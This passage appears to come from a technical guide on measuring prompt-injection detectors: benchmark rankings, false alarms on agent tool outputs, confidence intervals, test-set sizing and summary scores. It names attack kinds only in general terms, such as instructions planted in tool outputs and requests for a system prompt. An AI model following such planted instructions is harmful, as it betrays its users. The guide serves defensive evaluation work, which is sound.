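Liu measured the agreement between rankings of detectors with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. When detectors were ranked by false-positive rate, τ was 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, so about five out of six pairs of detectors came in the same order on both. When they were ranked by attacks caught, τ was 0.28 between the agent benchmarks, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.01 between BIPIA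 and AgentDojo.

With 15 detectors, none of the three lower figures is statistically distinguishable from zero, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Liu used default thresholds for false alarms but a separate threshold on each benchmark for attacks. And as Prismor shows, the rates can change even when the ranking stays consistent.

False-positive rates were low on ordinary text but much higher on tool outputs. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% and 67% of the tool outputs. Formatting accounts for part of the problem. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught almost the same share of attacks at its default threshold. At the stricter threshold, it still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

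Liu then examined the detectors' training data. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA. None of the attack strings in Liu's BIPIA test were among them, but the test strings came from the same generator as the training strings and appeared in the same kinds of document. The 95.1% therefore measures how well PIGuard handles new examples of a kind it was trained on.

PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had trained on attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no overlap between the test attacks and the datasets those training attacks came from.

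Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The results fit this explanation well, but only these two detectors had enough published information to check, and they differ in other ways too. The search also matched only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrased attacks. Even if the explanation is wrong, developers should test a detector on the outputs of their own agent's tools.

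### What a report should print

A report can show most of this in one table. The following invented breakdown matches detector B's totals on the 1,000 prompts:

| Kind of text | Source | In training data? | Prompts | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | | | **100** | **90** | **90%** |
| Direct instructions from a user | Public dataset | Same dataset | 60 | 59 | 98% |
| Instructions planted in tool outputs | Replayed agent tasks | No | 30 | 26 | 87% |
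| Polite requests for the system prompt | Written for the test | No | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| **Benign** | | | **900** | **60** | **6.7%** |
| Ordinary chat | Public dataset | Same dataset | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Tool outputs | Replayed agent tasks | No | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| Questions about security | Public forum | No | 100 | 38 | 38% |

The counts let readers recalculate the totals and see when a rate is based on very few prompts, as with the ten requests for the system prompt. The training column helps them judge which rates are likely to hold on new text. All the rows should use the same threshold, because a detector can't apply a different one to each kind of text unless the kind is known in advance.

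For a detector inside an agent, the report should also give the share of tasks that false alarms would interrupt. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of benign AgentDojo outputs, but 59.8% of the tasks contained at least one flagged output. False alarms also add up across the comments on a web page. Liu and colleagues calculate that, if errors were independent, a combination of detectors that flags 2.5% of harmless comments would flag about 15.5% of pages averaging 6.7 comments.

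### Weighting the parts to get one number

Sometimes a developer needs a single recall and a single false-positive rate. For the false-positive rate, it is best to weight each kind of benign text by its share of benign inputs in the intended application, which the operator can estimate from a sample of traffic. If 98% of a chatbot's benign inputs were ordinary chat and 2% were questions about security, B's false-positive rate would be about 1.5%. For an agent whose benign inputs were 99% tool outputs and 1% text about security, it would be about 6.3%. The test set's mix gives 6.7%, which greatly overestimates the chatbot's rate.

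Weights for attacks are harder to justify. Past attacks show what attackers have tried, but attackers can switch to whatever works. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows how common each kind of attack will be, and would give B a recall of 78% instead of 90%. They also give ten attacks of one kind as much influence as 60 of another, so a few lucky or unlucky results can move the average. A tester should fix the categories before seeing the results, and keep the same weights when comparing detectors.

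A report should give the lowest recall for any kind of attack alongside the average, because an attacker who discovers that weakness can use it every time. B's lowest recall is 50%, on polite requests for the system prompt. The test set has only ten of these, so the developer should next test many more.

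## How many attacks and benign prompts a test needs

Detector B caught five of the ten polite requests for the system prompt. With so few examples, its true recall on such requests could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Adding benign prompts to the test wouldn't narrow that range, because recall depends only on the attacks. A large test set can therefore still measure recall poorly if it contains few attacks.

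### Intervals for recall and false alarms

Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If a tester drew many test sets from the same source and calculated such an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate p measured on n independent examples, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Detector A caught 39 of 100 attacks, so the formula gives (0.409 ± 0.098) / 1.038, or about 30% to 49%. The same calculation for other results gives:

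| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A or B, 930 of 1,000 | 93% | 91.2% to 94.4% |
| Recall of A, 39 of 100 | 39% | 30% to 49% |
| Recall of B, 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| FPR of A, 9 of 900 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| FPR of B, 60 of 900 | 6.7% | 5.2% to 8.5% |
| Recall with only ten attacks, 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |

The interval for A's accuracy is about 3 points wide, while the interval for its recall is 19 points wide. If A's true recall were 30% instead of 49%, its accuracy would fall by only 1.9 points. With another 9,000 benign prompts, A's accuracy would be 98.4%, plus or minus a quarter of a point, but the interval for its recall would still be 30% to 49%.

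Many reports use a simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly on small samples. For 9 attacks caught out of 10, it gives an interval of 71% to 109%, and for 10 out of 10, it gives a zero-width interval at 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 examples, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook formula for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands, but few test sets have thousands of attacks of any one kind.

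### When a detector makes no errors

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If its true rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent benign prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so testers can use 3/n as the upper limit on the rate (the "rule of three").

Some of the detectors that Liu tested, including Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the 339 benign tool outputs from AgentDojo. By the rule of three, their false-positive rates on such outputs could still be as high as about 0.9%. A rate of that size is plausible, since Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the τ-bench outputs.

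The rule is a good approximation when n is above about 30. One test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* produced no false positives on eight clean prompts, which is too few for the rule. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of 31% for the false positive rate.

Showing that a false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with none flagged. Every false alarm raises the number needed:

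| False alarms in the test | Upper limit on the FPR | Benign prompts needed to show an FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | about 7,800 |
| 6 | 11.8 / n | about 11,800 |

A detector's false-alarm rate should be well below the target before a tester relies on the first row. A detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 benign prompts.

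Labelling errors also limit how low a false-positive rate a test can show. Shire and Kim give a Wilson interval of 0.1% to 2.8% for the label-error rate among the hard negatives in PIDS-Bench, where the two checkers disagreed on one of 200 labels. If 0.5% of 3,000 "benign" prompts were really attacks, a perfect detector would flag those 15 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The tester would need to recheck every flagged prompt by hand.

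### Paraphrases, templates and outputs from one task

All these calculations assume independent examples. Five paraphrases of one attack are not independent, since a detector that misses the first will probably miss the others. The same is true of attacks built from one template and of several tool outputs from one task. The 339 AgentDojo outputs came from 97 tasks. If the outputs within a task always had the same result, they would count as only 97 examples, and the upper limit for a detector that flagged none would be 3.1% instead of 0.9%. The real limit is probably between the two.

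Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ × (average group size − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent examples. Suppose A's 100 attacks were 20 attacks in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect would be 3, so the 100 attacks would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the interval for A's recall would widen from 30–49% to about 24–56%.

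The loss can be large. On a reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On another such test, the standard error rose by only 10%, so testers need to measure the effect on their own data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

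Testers can correct the interval by resampling whole groups. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of how well language models recognise social engineering, does this with 20 families of related scenarios:

1. Draw 20 families at random, allowing the same family to come up more than once.
2. Keep every variant of each family drawn, and calculate the rate on the resulting set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
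4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 rates as the ends of the interval.

*MemForm* (2026), which tests attacks on the memory of agents, resamples whole cases for the same reason. Shire and Kim resampled individual prompts. Their test split can contain several paraphrases of one original prompt, so their intervals may be too narrow.

If the detector made no errors, resampling groups gives an interval with no width, because every resample has an error rate of zero. In that case, it is better to apply the rule of three to the number of groups. The method also needs enough groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as a common minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping, which suggests some caution about intervals based on 20 families.

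With only a handful of templates, resampling can't show how a detector would handle a new one. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the attacks in Liu's AgentDojo test with three templates and 87.9% in the test with five other templates. The two results together are better evidence of how it handles new templates than a narrow interval from the first test alone, although two of the five were variants of a template in the first test.

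### Near-duplicates in the training data

Duplicates within a test set make a result look too precise, and test prompts that duplicate training data make it too high. Suppose a detector catches 60% of new attacks and every attack that closely resembles one it trained on. If a quarter of the test attacks are such near-duplicates, its measured recall will be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%. Adding more prompts with the same overlap would narrow the confidence interval around 70%, even though the detector catches only 60% of new attacks.

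Shire and Kim kept all paraphrases of a prompt in one split. They also checked their tests in specialised fields for near-duplicates and removed prompts whose character sequences closely matched those of a training prompt.

Even then, test prompts can share a style with the training data, as the prompts written by GPT-4o mini do in PIDS-Bench. A simple detector based on word frequencies had an F1 score of 0.996 on those test prompts and 0.947 on the rest. Part of this gap may be because the generated prompts are easier for any detector to classify.

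PIGuard's results on BIPIA also suggest that removing exact copies may not be enough. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half in PIGuard's training data. Leaving out that half of the attacks lowered PIGuard's recall only from 97.9% to 95.1%, still far above its 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, so its low false-positive rate on BIPIA may be lower than it would be on emails it wasn't trained on.

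### Choosing the size of each class

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) argue that a benchmark's size should depend on how precisely it must measure each rate and which kinds of case it must cover. They write about deepfake fraud, but the same approach works for prompt-injection tests.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two detectors for an agent. A 5-point difference in recall would change the decision, and the false-positive rate must be below 0.5%.

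The developer starts with the attacks. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models on the same test. For two detectors that each give one fixed answer per attack, it becomes

attacks needed = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the smallest difference in recall that matters and d is the share of attacks on which the detectors disagree. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, with a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The developer can estimate d from a small trial. If it is 15%, the test needs 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 463 attacks. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many. Running both detectors on the same attacks also saves work, since comparing recalls of 90% and 85% on separate sets would take about 683 attacks for each detector. *evalci* (2026), a Python library,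 can do similar calculations.

The developer sets the number of benign prompts separately. If the detector raises no false alarms, 600 prompts are enough to show a false-alarm rate below 0.5%. But a detector with a true rate of 0.2% has only a 30% chance of flagging none of them. With 2,400 prompts, the developer can allow up to six false alarms, because the upper bound for six is 11.8, and 11.8 / 2,400 is just under 0.5%. The same detector then has about an 80% chance of passing.

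Finally, the developer sets a minimum size for each subgroup that the report will discuss. With 100 attacks of one kind, a recall of 90% has an interval of 83% to 94%. Shire and Kim aimed for 200 of each kind, which would narrow the interval to 85–93%, but after removing duplicates they had only 152 tool injections and 145 encoded attacks. Biswas instead sets a minimum number of errors, and reports a measure of how severe a detector's misses are only if there are at least ten. A detector with 90% recall needs about 100 attacks to produce ten misses.

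For five kinds of attack, the plan is:

| Part of the test set | Purpose | Independent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Detect a 5-point difference in recall (463), with at least 100 of each kind | 500 |
| Benign texts in the proportions expected in use | Show an FPR below 0.5% | 2,400 |
| Hard negatives, reported separately | Measure their FPR to within about 5 points | 400 |
| **Total** | | **3,300** |

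If each attack came in three wordings with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2, and the developer would need 1,000 attack prompts instead of 500. Collecting more distinct attacks is usually a better use of effort than paraphrasing existing ones.

A test that also sets the detector's threshold may need even more benign examples. At Liu's 1% false-positive rate, a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks. With 432 attacks, the Wilson interval would be about 51% to 60% if the threshold were fixed, but Liu's interval, which allowed for uncertainty in the threshold, was 26.6% to 75.2%. One percent of the 585 benign outputs is about six, so a few high-scoring outputs could move the threshold substantially.

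### Why adding extra attacks is sound

About 15% of the planned test set is attacks, probably far more than the agent would encounter in use. But a similarly sized sample of real traffic would probably contain too few attacks to measure recall precisely. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, 3,300 inputs would contain about three, and a detector that caught two of them could have a recall anywhere from 21% to 94%. Finding 500 attacks this way would mean labeling about 500,000 inputs.

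Oversampling attacks is therefore good practice for measuring recall, and it doesn't bias the result. The extra attacks should be distinct, and the tester should choose them without looking at which ones a detector misses, because favoring those would make the test unfairly hard for that detector.

However, testers should not read accuracy or precision directly from the enriched set. Ho and colleagues give the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate conversations. Its precision would be 94% on a test set with 15% attacks, but 47.6% if 1% of conversations were attacks and 8.3% if 0.1% were. Testers should report recall and the false-positive rate from the enriched set, then use them to calculate accuracy and precision for the share of attacks expected in use.

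## Choosing a summary score and an alarm threshold

Recall and the false-positive rate are two numbers for each detector, but most papers and leaderboards rank detectors by one. Accuracy is the most familiar way to combine the two rates. The common alternatives weigh the errors differently, and several also change with the share of attacks in the test set. Most depend on the detector's threshold, which someone has to choose.

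### Scores at one threshold

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall and the share of benign prompts that the detector passes:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2

It equals ordinary accuracy on an evenly split test set.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

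True negatives don't appear in this formula, so F1 gives no direct credit for passing benign prompts.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's decisions. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when the decisions are unrelated to the labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

If detectors A and B keep their error rates, they score as follows on three mixes:

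| Score | Detector | 50% attacks | 10% attacks | 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | 69% | 93% | 98.9% |
| | B | 91.7% | 93% | 93.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | A | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| | B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| F1 | A | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| | B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| MCC | A | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| | B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

B is well ahead of A on every score when half the prompts are attacks. When only 0.1% are attacks, A is ahead on every score except balanced accuracy. A overtakes B on accuracy once there are more than nine benign prompts per attack, on F1 at 30 per attack, and on MCC at about 72.

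The appendix of *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, shows where the mix enters F1. In the notation used here, its formula is

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + ((1 − π) / π) × FPR)

The ratio (1 − π) / π is the number of benign prompts per attack. When attacks make up 0.1% of the test set, this ratio is 999, so B's false-positive rate of 6.7% adds 66.6 to a denominator that would otherwise be 1.9.

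F1 can also be high when attacks are common, even if the program can't tell attacks from other prompts. A program that labels every prompt an attack has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of attacks. That is 0.67 on an evenly split set and 0.94 on the pooled set of 47,611 prompts described earlier, where 88.2% were attacks.

Some papers use macro-F1 to avoid this. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with attacks as the positive class and one with benign prompts as the positive class. The always-attack program scores only 0.33 on an evenly split set. But macro-F1 still depends on the mix. B's score falls from 0.92 when attacks make up 50% of the set to 0.50 when they make up 0.1%.

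Balanced accuracy is the best of the four scores for comparing results from test sets with different shares of attacks, because it is the only one in the table that doesn't change with that share. But it is a poor guide to how much work a detector's false alarms create. When 0.1% of prompts are attacks, B still has a balanced accuracy of 91.7%, but 74 of every 75 prompts it flags are harmless.

### Scores that cover every threshold

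Two other popular summary scores use the detector's raw scores, so the tester doesn't have to pick a threshold. Both come from curves that the tester draws by moving the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random scores. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counting as half. Because each comparison uses one prompt from each class, the number of prompts in each class doesn't affect the area's expected value.

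Testers often approximate the area under the precision-recall curve by average precision. To compute average precision, they set the threshold at each attack's score in turn, measure precision there, and take the mean.

The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on the mix of attacks and benign prompts, even for a useless detector. Random scores put the same share of attacks and benign prompts above any threshold, so precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, is always about π, and so is the area. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the example of a set with ten negatives for every positive, where a random classifier's area is 0.09, compared with 0.5 in an evenly split set. An area of 0.6 would be a large improvement on chance in the first set but a small one in the second.

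### The dispute over the two areas

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall curves when positives are rare, even though the baseline of these curves changes with the share of positives. They worry that people misread ROC curves. A false-positive rate of 1% looks excellent on an ROC plot, but it can mean far more false alarms than correct detections when attacks are rare.

In their example, a classifier catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags 40% of negatives. Its precision is 60% with ten positives and ten negatives, but 33% with five positives and 15 negatives. Its point on the ROC plot is the same in both cases.

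Many researchers have since turned this into a general rule that the precision-recall area is the better score for imbalanced data. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the rule is wrong. It proves that the two areas differ mainly in how they weight ranking mistakes, where a mistake is a benign example ranked immediately above an attack. Correcting any mistake raises the ROC area by the same amount, but it raises the precision-recall area more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking.

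For example, take ten prompts in order of score, with attacks in second and eighth place:

| Ranking | Places of the two attacks | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2nd and 8th | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| After correcting the mistake near the top | 1st and 8th | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| After correcting the mistake near the bottom | 2nd and 7th | 0.63 | 0.39 |

McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are much worse than misses and only the highest-scoring cases matter, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. They recommend the ROC area when misses are especially harmful, or when nobody yet knows how people will use the classifier. They don't object to reporting both.

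They also warn that choosing models by precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. At each step, the program tried 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the one that scored highest. Selecting by precision-recall area improved the ranking in the first group but worsened it in the second, while selecting by ROC area improved it in both. The effect was milder and less consistent on four real datasets, where the groups' shares of positives were closer together. If an injection test pools sources with very different shares of attacks, precision-recall area might similarly favour detectors that do well on the attack-heavy sources.

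McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the precision-recall area was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Others have also defended the ROC curve. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, use simulations and a case from biology to argue that the usual criticism misinterprets the difference between the ROC and precision-recall curves. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", and explains that the area under the precision-recall curve tends to be lower on imbalanced data because it measures something else. But *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a review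 of how to choose scores, still says the precision-recall curve is often more informative for skewed data.

The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a reader can't judge the number of false alarms from a ROC curve without knowing the share of attacks. McDermott and colleagues correctly point out that this doesn't make the precision-recall area better than the ROC area for ranking models. For injection detectors, their criteria give reasons to prefer each area. Frequent false alarms force operators to use high thresholds, which makes mistakes near the top of the ranking more important, but a missed attack can do great harm. Neither area is a good substitute for measuring the detector over the range of thresholds operators would use.

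### Precision at a fixed reference prevalence

Some researchers keep precision but remove its dependence on the test set's mix. Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, choose a reference prevalence, π₀, and calculate what precision would be if that share of examples were positive:

precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + FP × π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)))

For detector B, a test set with 10% attacks gave 90 correct flags and 60 false alarms. With a reference prevalence of 0.1%, the formula multiplies the false alarms by 111, so precision is 90 / (90 + 6,660), or 1.3%. For detector A, it is 39 / (39 + 999), or 3.8%. If testers use this adjusted precision to calculate F1 and the precision-recall area, they can compare those scores across test sets with different shares of attacks.

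Siblini and colleagues tested these versions on a million artificial examples, reducing the share of positives from 50% to 0.1% while leaving the two classes otherwise unchanged. The ordinary scores changed substantially, but the fixed-prevalence scores hardly changed. On real credit-card fraud data, their formula gave almost the same results as randomly removing examples to reach the reference mix and averaging over 1,000 random draws.

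Removing examples just once is riskier. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that changing the mix of classes can change how classifiers rank, but that cutting a test set down to match the real mix is unnecessary and can cause large errors. Matching a prevalence of 0.1% with the 900 benign prompts used for A and B would leave about one attack in the test set.

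The reference prevalence still affects the ranking. B has a higher F1 than A at 5% but a lower one at 1%. Siblini and colleagues therefore advise choosing a value that suits the task. A value of 50% would be arbitrary for fraud detection, and they found that it made the scores rank models more like the ROC area does. They also ranked 30 models on each of 614 prediction problems. Most had fairly balanced classes, and on those the scores largely agreed. On the four problems with under 1% positives, the scores often disagreed about which model was best, so the choice of score matters most when attacks are rare.

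### A precision-recall area of 0.973 with 12.5% recall

The test by Lan and colleagues at eBay shows how much the area under a precision-recall curve can depend on the share of attacks in the test set. They compared four detectors on the pooled set, which was 88.2% attacks. The detectors included Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each decision, and GPT-5.5, used as a judge to estimate the probability of an attack.

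| Detector | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Recall at 1% FPR | Miss rate at threshold 0.5 | FPR at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 0.897 | 0.977 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 0.973 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.757 | 0.920 | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller version) | 0.714 | 0.908 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% |

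Jev's area under the precision-recall curve is 0.973, but it catches only one attack in eight at a 1% false-positive rate. At that threshold, it would flag about 5,250 attacks and 56 benign prompts. Its precision would be 99%, mainly because the test set has more than seven attacks for every benign prompt. Even flagging every prompt would give a precision of 88.2%, so no reasonable detector could have a low area on this set. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 has an area of 0.908, barely above the 0.882 expected from random scores.

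Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the high areas under the curves partly reflect the share of attacks, and conclude that none of the four could safely block prompts on its own at a low false-positive rate on this mixture. The judge has the largest area under both curves but catches fewer attacks than Jev at a 1% false-positive rate. Accuracy is no better a guide. At the 0.5 threshold, it is about 83% for the judge, 42% for Jev and 17% for the larger Prompt Guard, all below the 88.2% for labelling everything an attack.

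The recall figures don't depend on the ratio of attacks to benign prompts, but they do depend on where the prompts came from. The 12.5% mainly measures how well Jev separates BIPIA's planted instructions from the benign text in PIDS-Bench.

### Recall at a low false-positive rate

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures a detector in the range where an operator might use it. To calculate it for a target of 1%, a tester can follow these steps:

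1. Run the detector on benign prompts set aside for this purpose, and record their scores.
2. Sort the scores and place the threshold so that 1% of them are above it. With 2,400 benign prompts, that is the 24 highest.
3. Keep this threshold and run the detector on a separate test set.
4. Report the share of attacks flagged in the test set, along with the share of benign prompts flagged, which may not be exactly 1%.

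The first two steps need no attacks, but the kind of benign prompt used matters a great deal. A tester who includes many hard negatives will usually need a higher threshold, which lowers recall.

Jacob and colleagues used this kind of score to compare earlier detectors with their own, PromptShield. They calculated recall and the false-positive rate across many thresholds, then interpolated between them to find one that gave a false-positive rate within a quarter of the target. Their test had about 24,000 prompts:

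| Detector | ROC area | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI's second detector | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

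At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, PromptShield caught 65.3% of attacks, and Prompt Guard, the best earlier detector, caught 9.4%. The area under the ROC curve was a poor predictor of detection at low FPRs. Prompt Guard had a much larger area than InjecGuard, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at 1% FPR. A detector with an area of 0.998 still missed more than a third of attacks at 0.1% FPR. The area covers FPRs from 0% to 100%, so the part below 0.1% is a thousandth of the plot's width.

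PromptShield's lead over the others probably comes partly from its training. Jacob and colleagues used different datasets for training and testing, but both sets contain attacks made with the same four methods. The phrases that introduce the injected instruction differ between the two sets, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. Model size also mattered. With the same training data, the version built on DeBERTa, which is similar in size to most of the earlier detectors, caught less than half as many attacks at 1% FPR as the larger version.

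A detector's threshold may need to move far from its default to reach a low false-positive rate. At the default of 0.5, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of benign prompts. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to lower the false-positive rate to about 1%, which reduced recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at the same false-positive rate on its own test data. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is therefore comparable between detectors only when the testers used the same attacks and benign prompts.

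### When no threshold gives the target rate

The table shows two zeros at 0.05%, for the DeBERTa version of PromptShield and for ProtectAI's second detector. Jacob and colleagues explain that these mean no usable threshold reached the target. This can happen when too many benign prompts share the highest score, because the detector then has to flag all of them or none.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a tool that checks agents' actions, reports a benchmark of 500 misaligned and 500 benign examples of agents at work. With the small model GPT-4.1 nano, the tool had a ROC area of 0.943 but a recall of 0% at 1% FPR. Its precision at 80% recall was 98.2%, which implies that it wrongly flagged only seven or eight of the 500 benign examples, or about 1.5%.

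So recall was at least 80% at an FPR of about 1.5% and zero at 1%. The model probably gave its top confidence score to most of the attacks and to those seven or eight benign examples, so no threshold could separate them. The 0% is correct for an operator with a strict 1% limit, but one who could accept 1.5% would find the checker useful. Reporting recall at several false-positive rates, or showing the low-FPR end of the ROC curve, would make this difference visible. OpenAI's default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of attacks at 1% FPR on the same examples.

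### Different winners in different tests

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* compares macro-F1 with recall at low false-positive rates on several test sets. Its detectors include one based on word frequencies (TF-IDF), one based on the meaning of sentences, and the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Some versions also use hand-written rules that look for structures common in attacks, such as an attempt to imitate a system message. Each result is the average of three runs with different training samples:

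| Test set | Best macro-F1 | Its recall at 1% FPR | A rival with better recall | Rival's macro-F1 | Rival's recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | RoBERTa with rules, 0.95 | 56% | DeBERTa | 0.93 | 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, 0.75 | 34% | RoBERTa with rules | 0.75 | 46% |
| Injections and NotInject's hard negatives | TF-IDF, 0.81 | 23% | DeBERTa | 0.73 | 35% |
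| Qualifire's injections and benign prompts | Sentence meaning with rules, 0.73 | 6% | RoBERTa with rules | 0.64 | 12% |

On every test set, the detector with the best macro-F1 caught fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate than at least one other detector. Choosing by macro-F1 works especially badly in the last row, where the top-scoring detector caught only about 6% of attacks at that rate.

Some of these differences are based on very few benign prompts. The test set drawn from the training sources has 40, so 1% of them is less than half a prompt. The set with NotInject has 339, so three or four high-scoring ones determine the result. DeBERTa's recall on that set also had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three runs. The Qualifire result is more reliable, with 1,993 benign prompts and standard deviations below one percentage point for both detectors.

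The study also tested LLM Guard, an existing tool that uses ProtectAI's second detector. On the Qualifire prompts, it had the highest recall of any detector compared, at false-positive rates of both 1% and 5%. On the set with hard negatives, it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and only 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. For most operators, recall at a low false-positive rate is a better single score than macro-F1, but they still need to test a detector on the kind of text it will screen.

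Even scores meant to cover the same range can rank detectors differently. Shire and Kim report that their DeBERTa detector caught 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 96.3% for DistilBERT. But DistilBERT has the higher partial ROC area, 0.937 to 0.850, over false-positive rates below 10%. The two DeBERTa figures can't describe the same curve. Lowering the threshold can't reduce recall, so a detector with 98.4% recall at a 1% false-positive rate must have a partial area of at least 0.886. The partial areas may come from different data than the recall figures, and they don't show that DistilBERT is better at low false-positive rates.

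### Setting the threshold on separate data

A tester who sets the threshold on the test set uses its labels to tune the detector. If the target is 1% FPR, the measured rate will be 1% even if the rate on new prompts would be different. If the aim is the highest F1 or accuracy, the tester picks the threshold that happens to suit these prompts. Developers therefore usually divide their data into a training set for the model, a validation set for the threshold and a test set for the final measurement.

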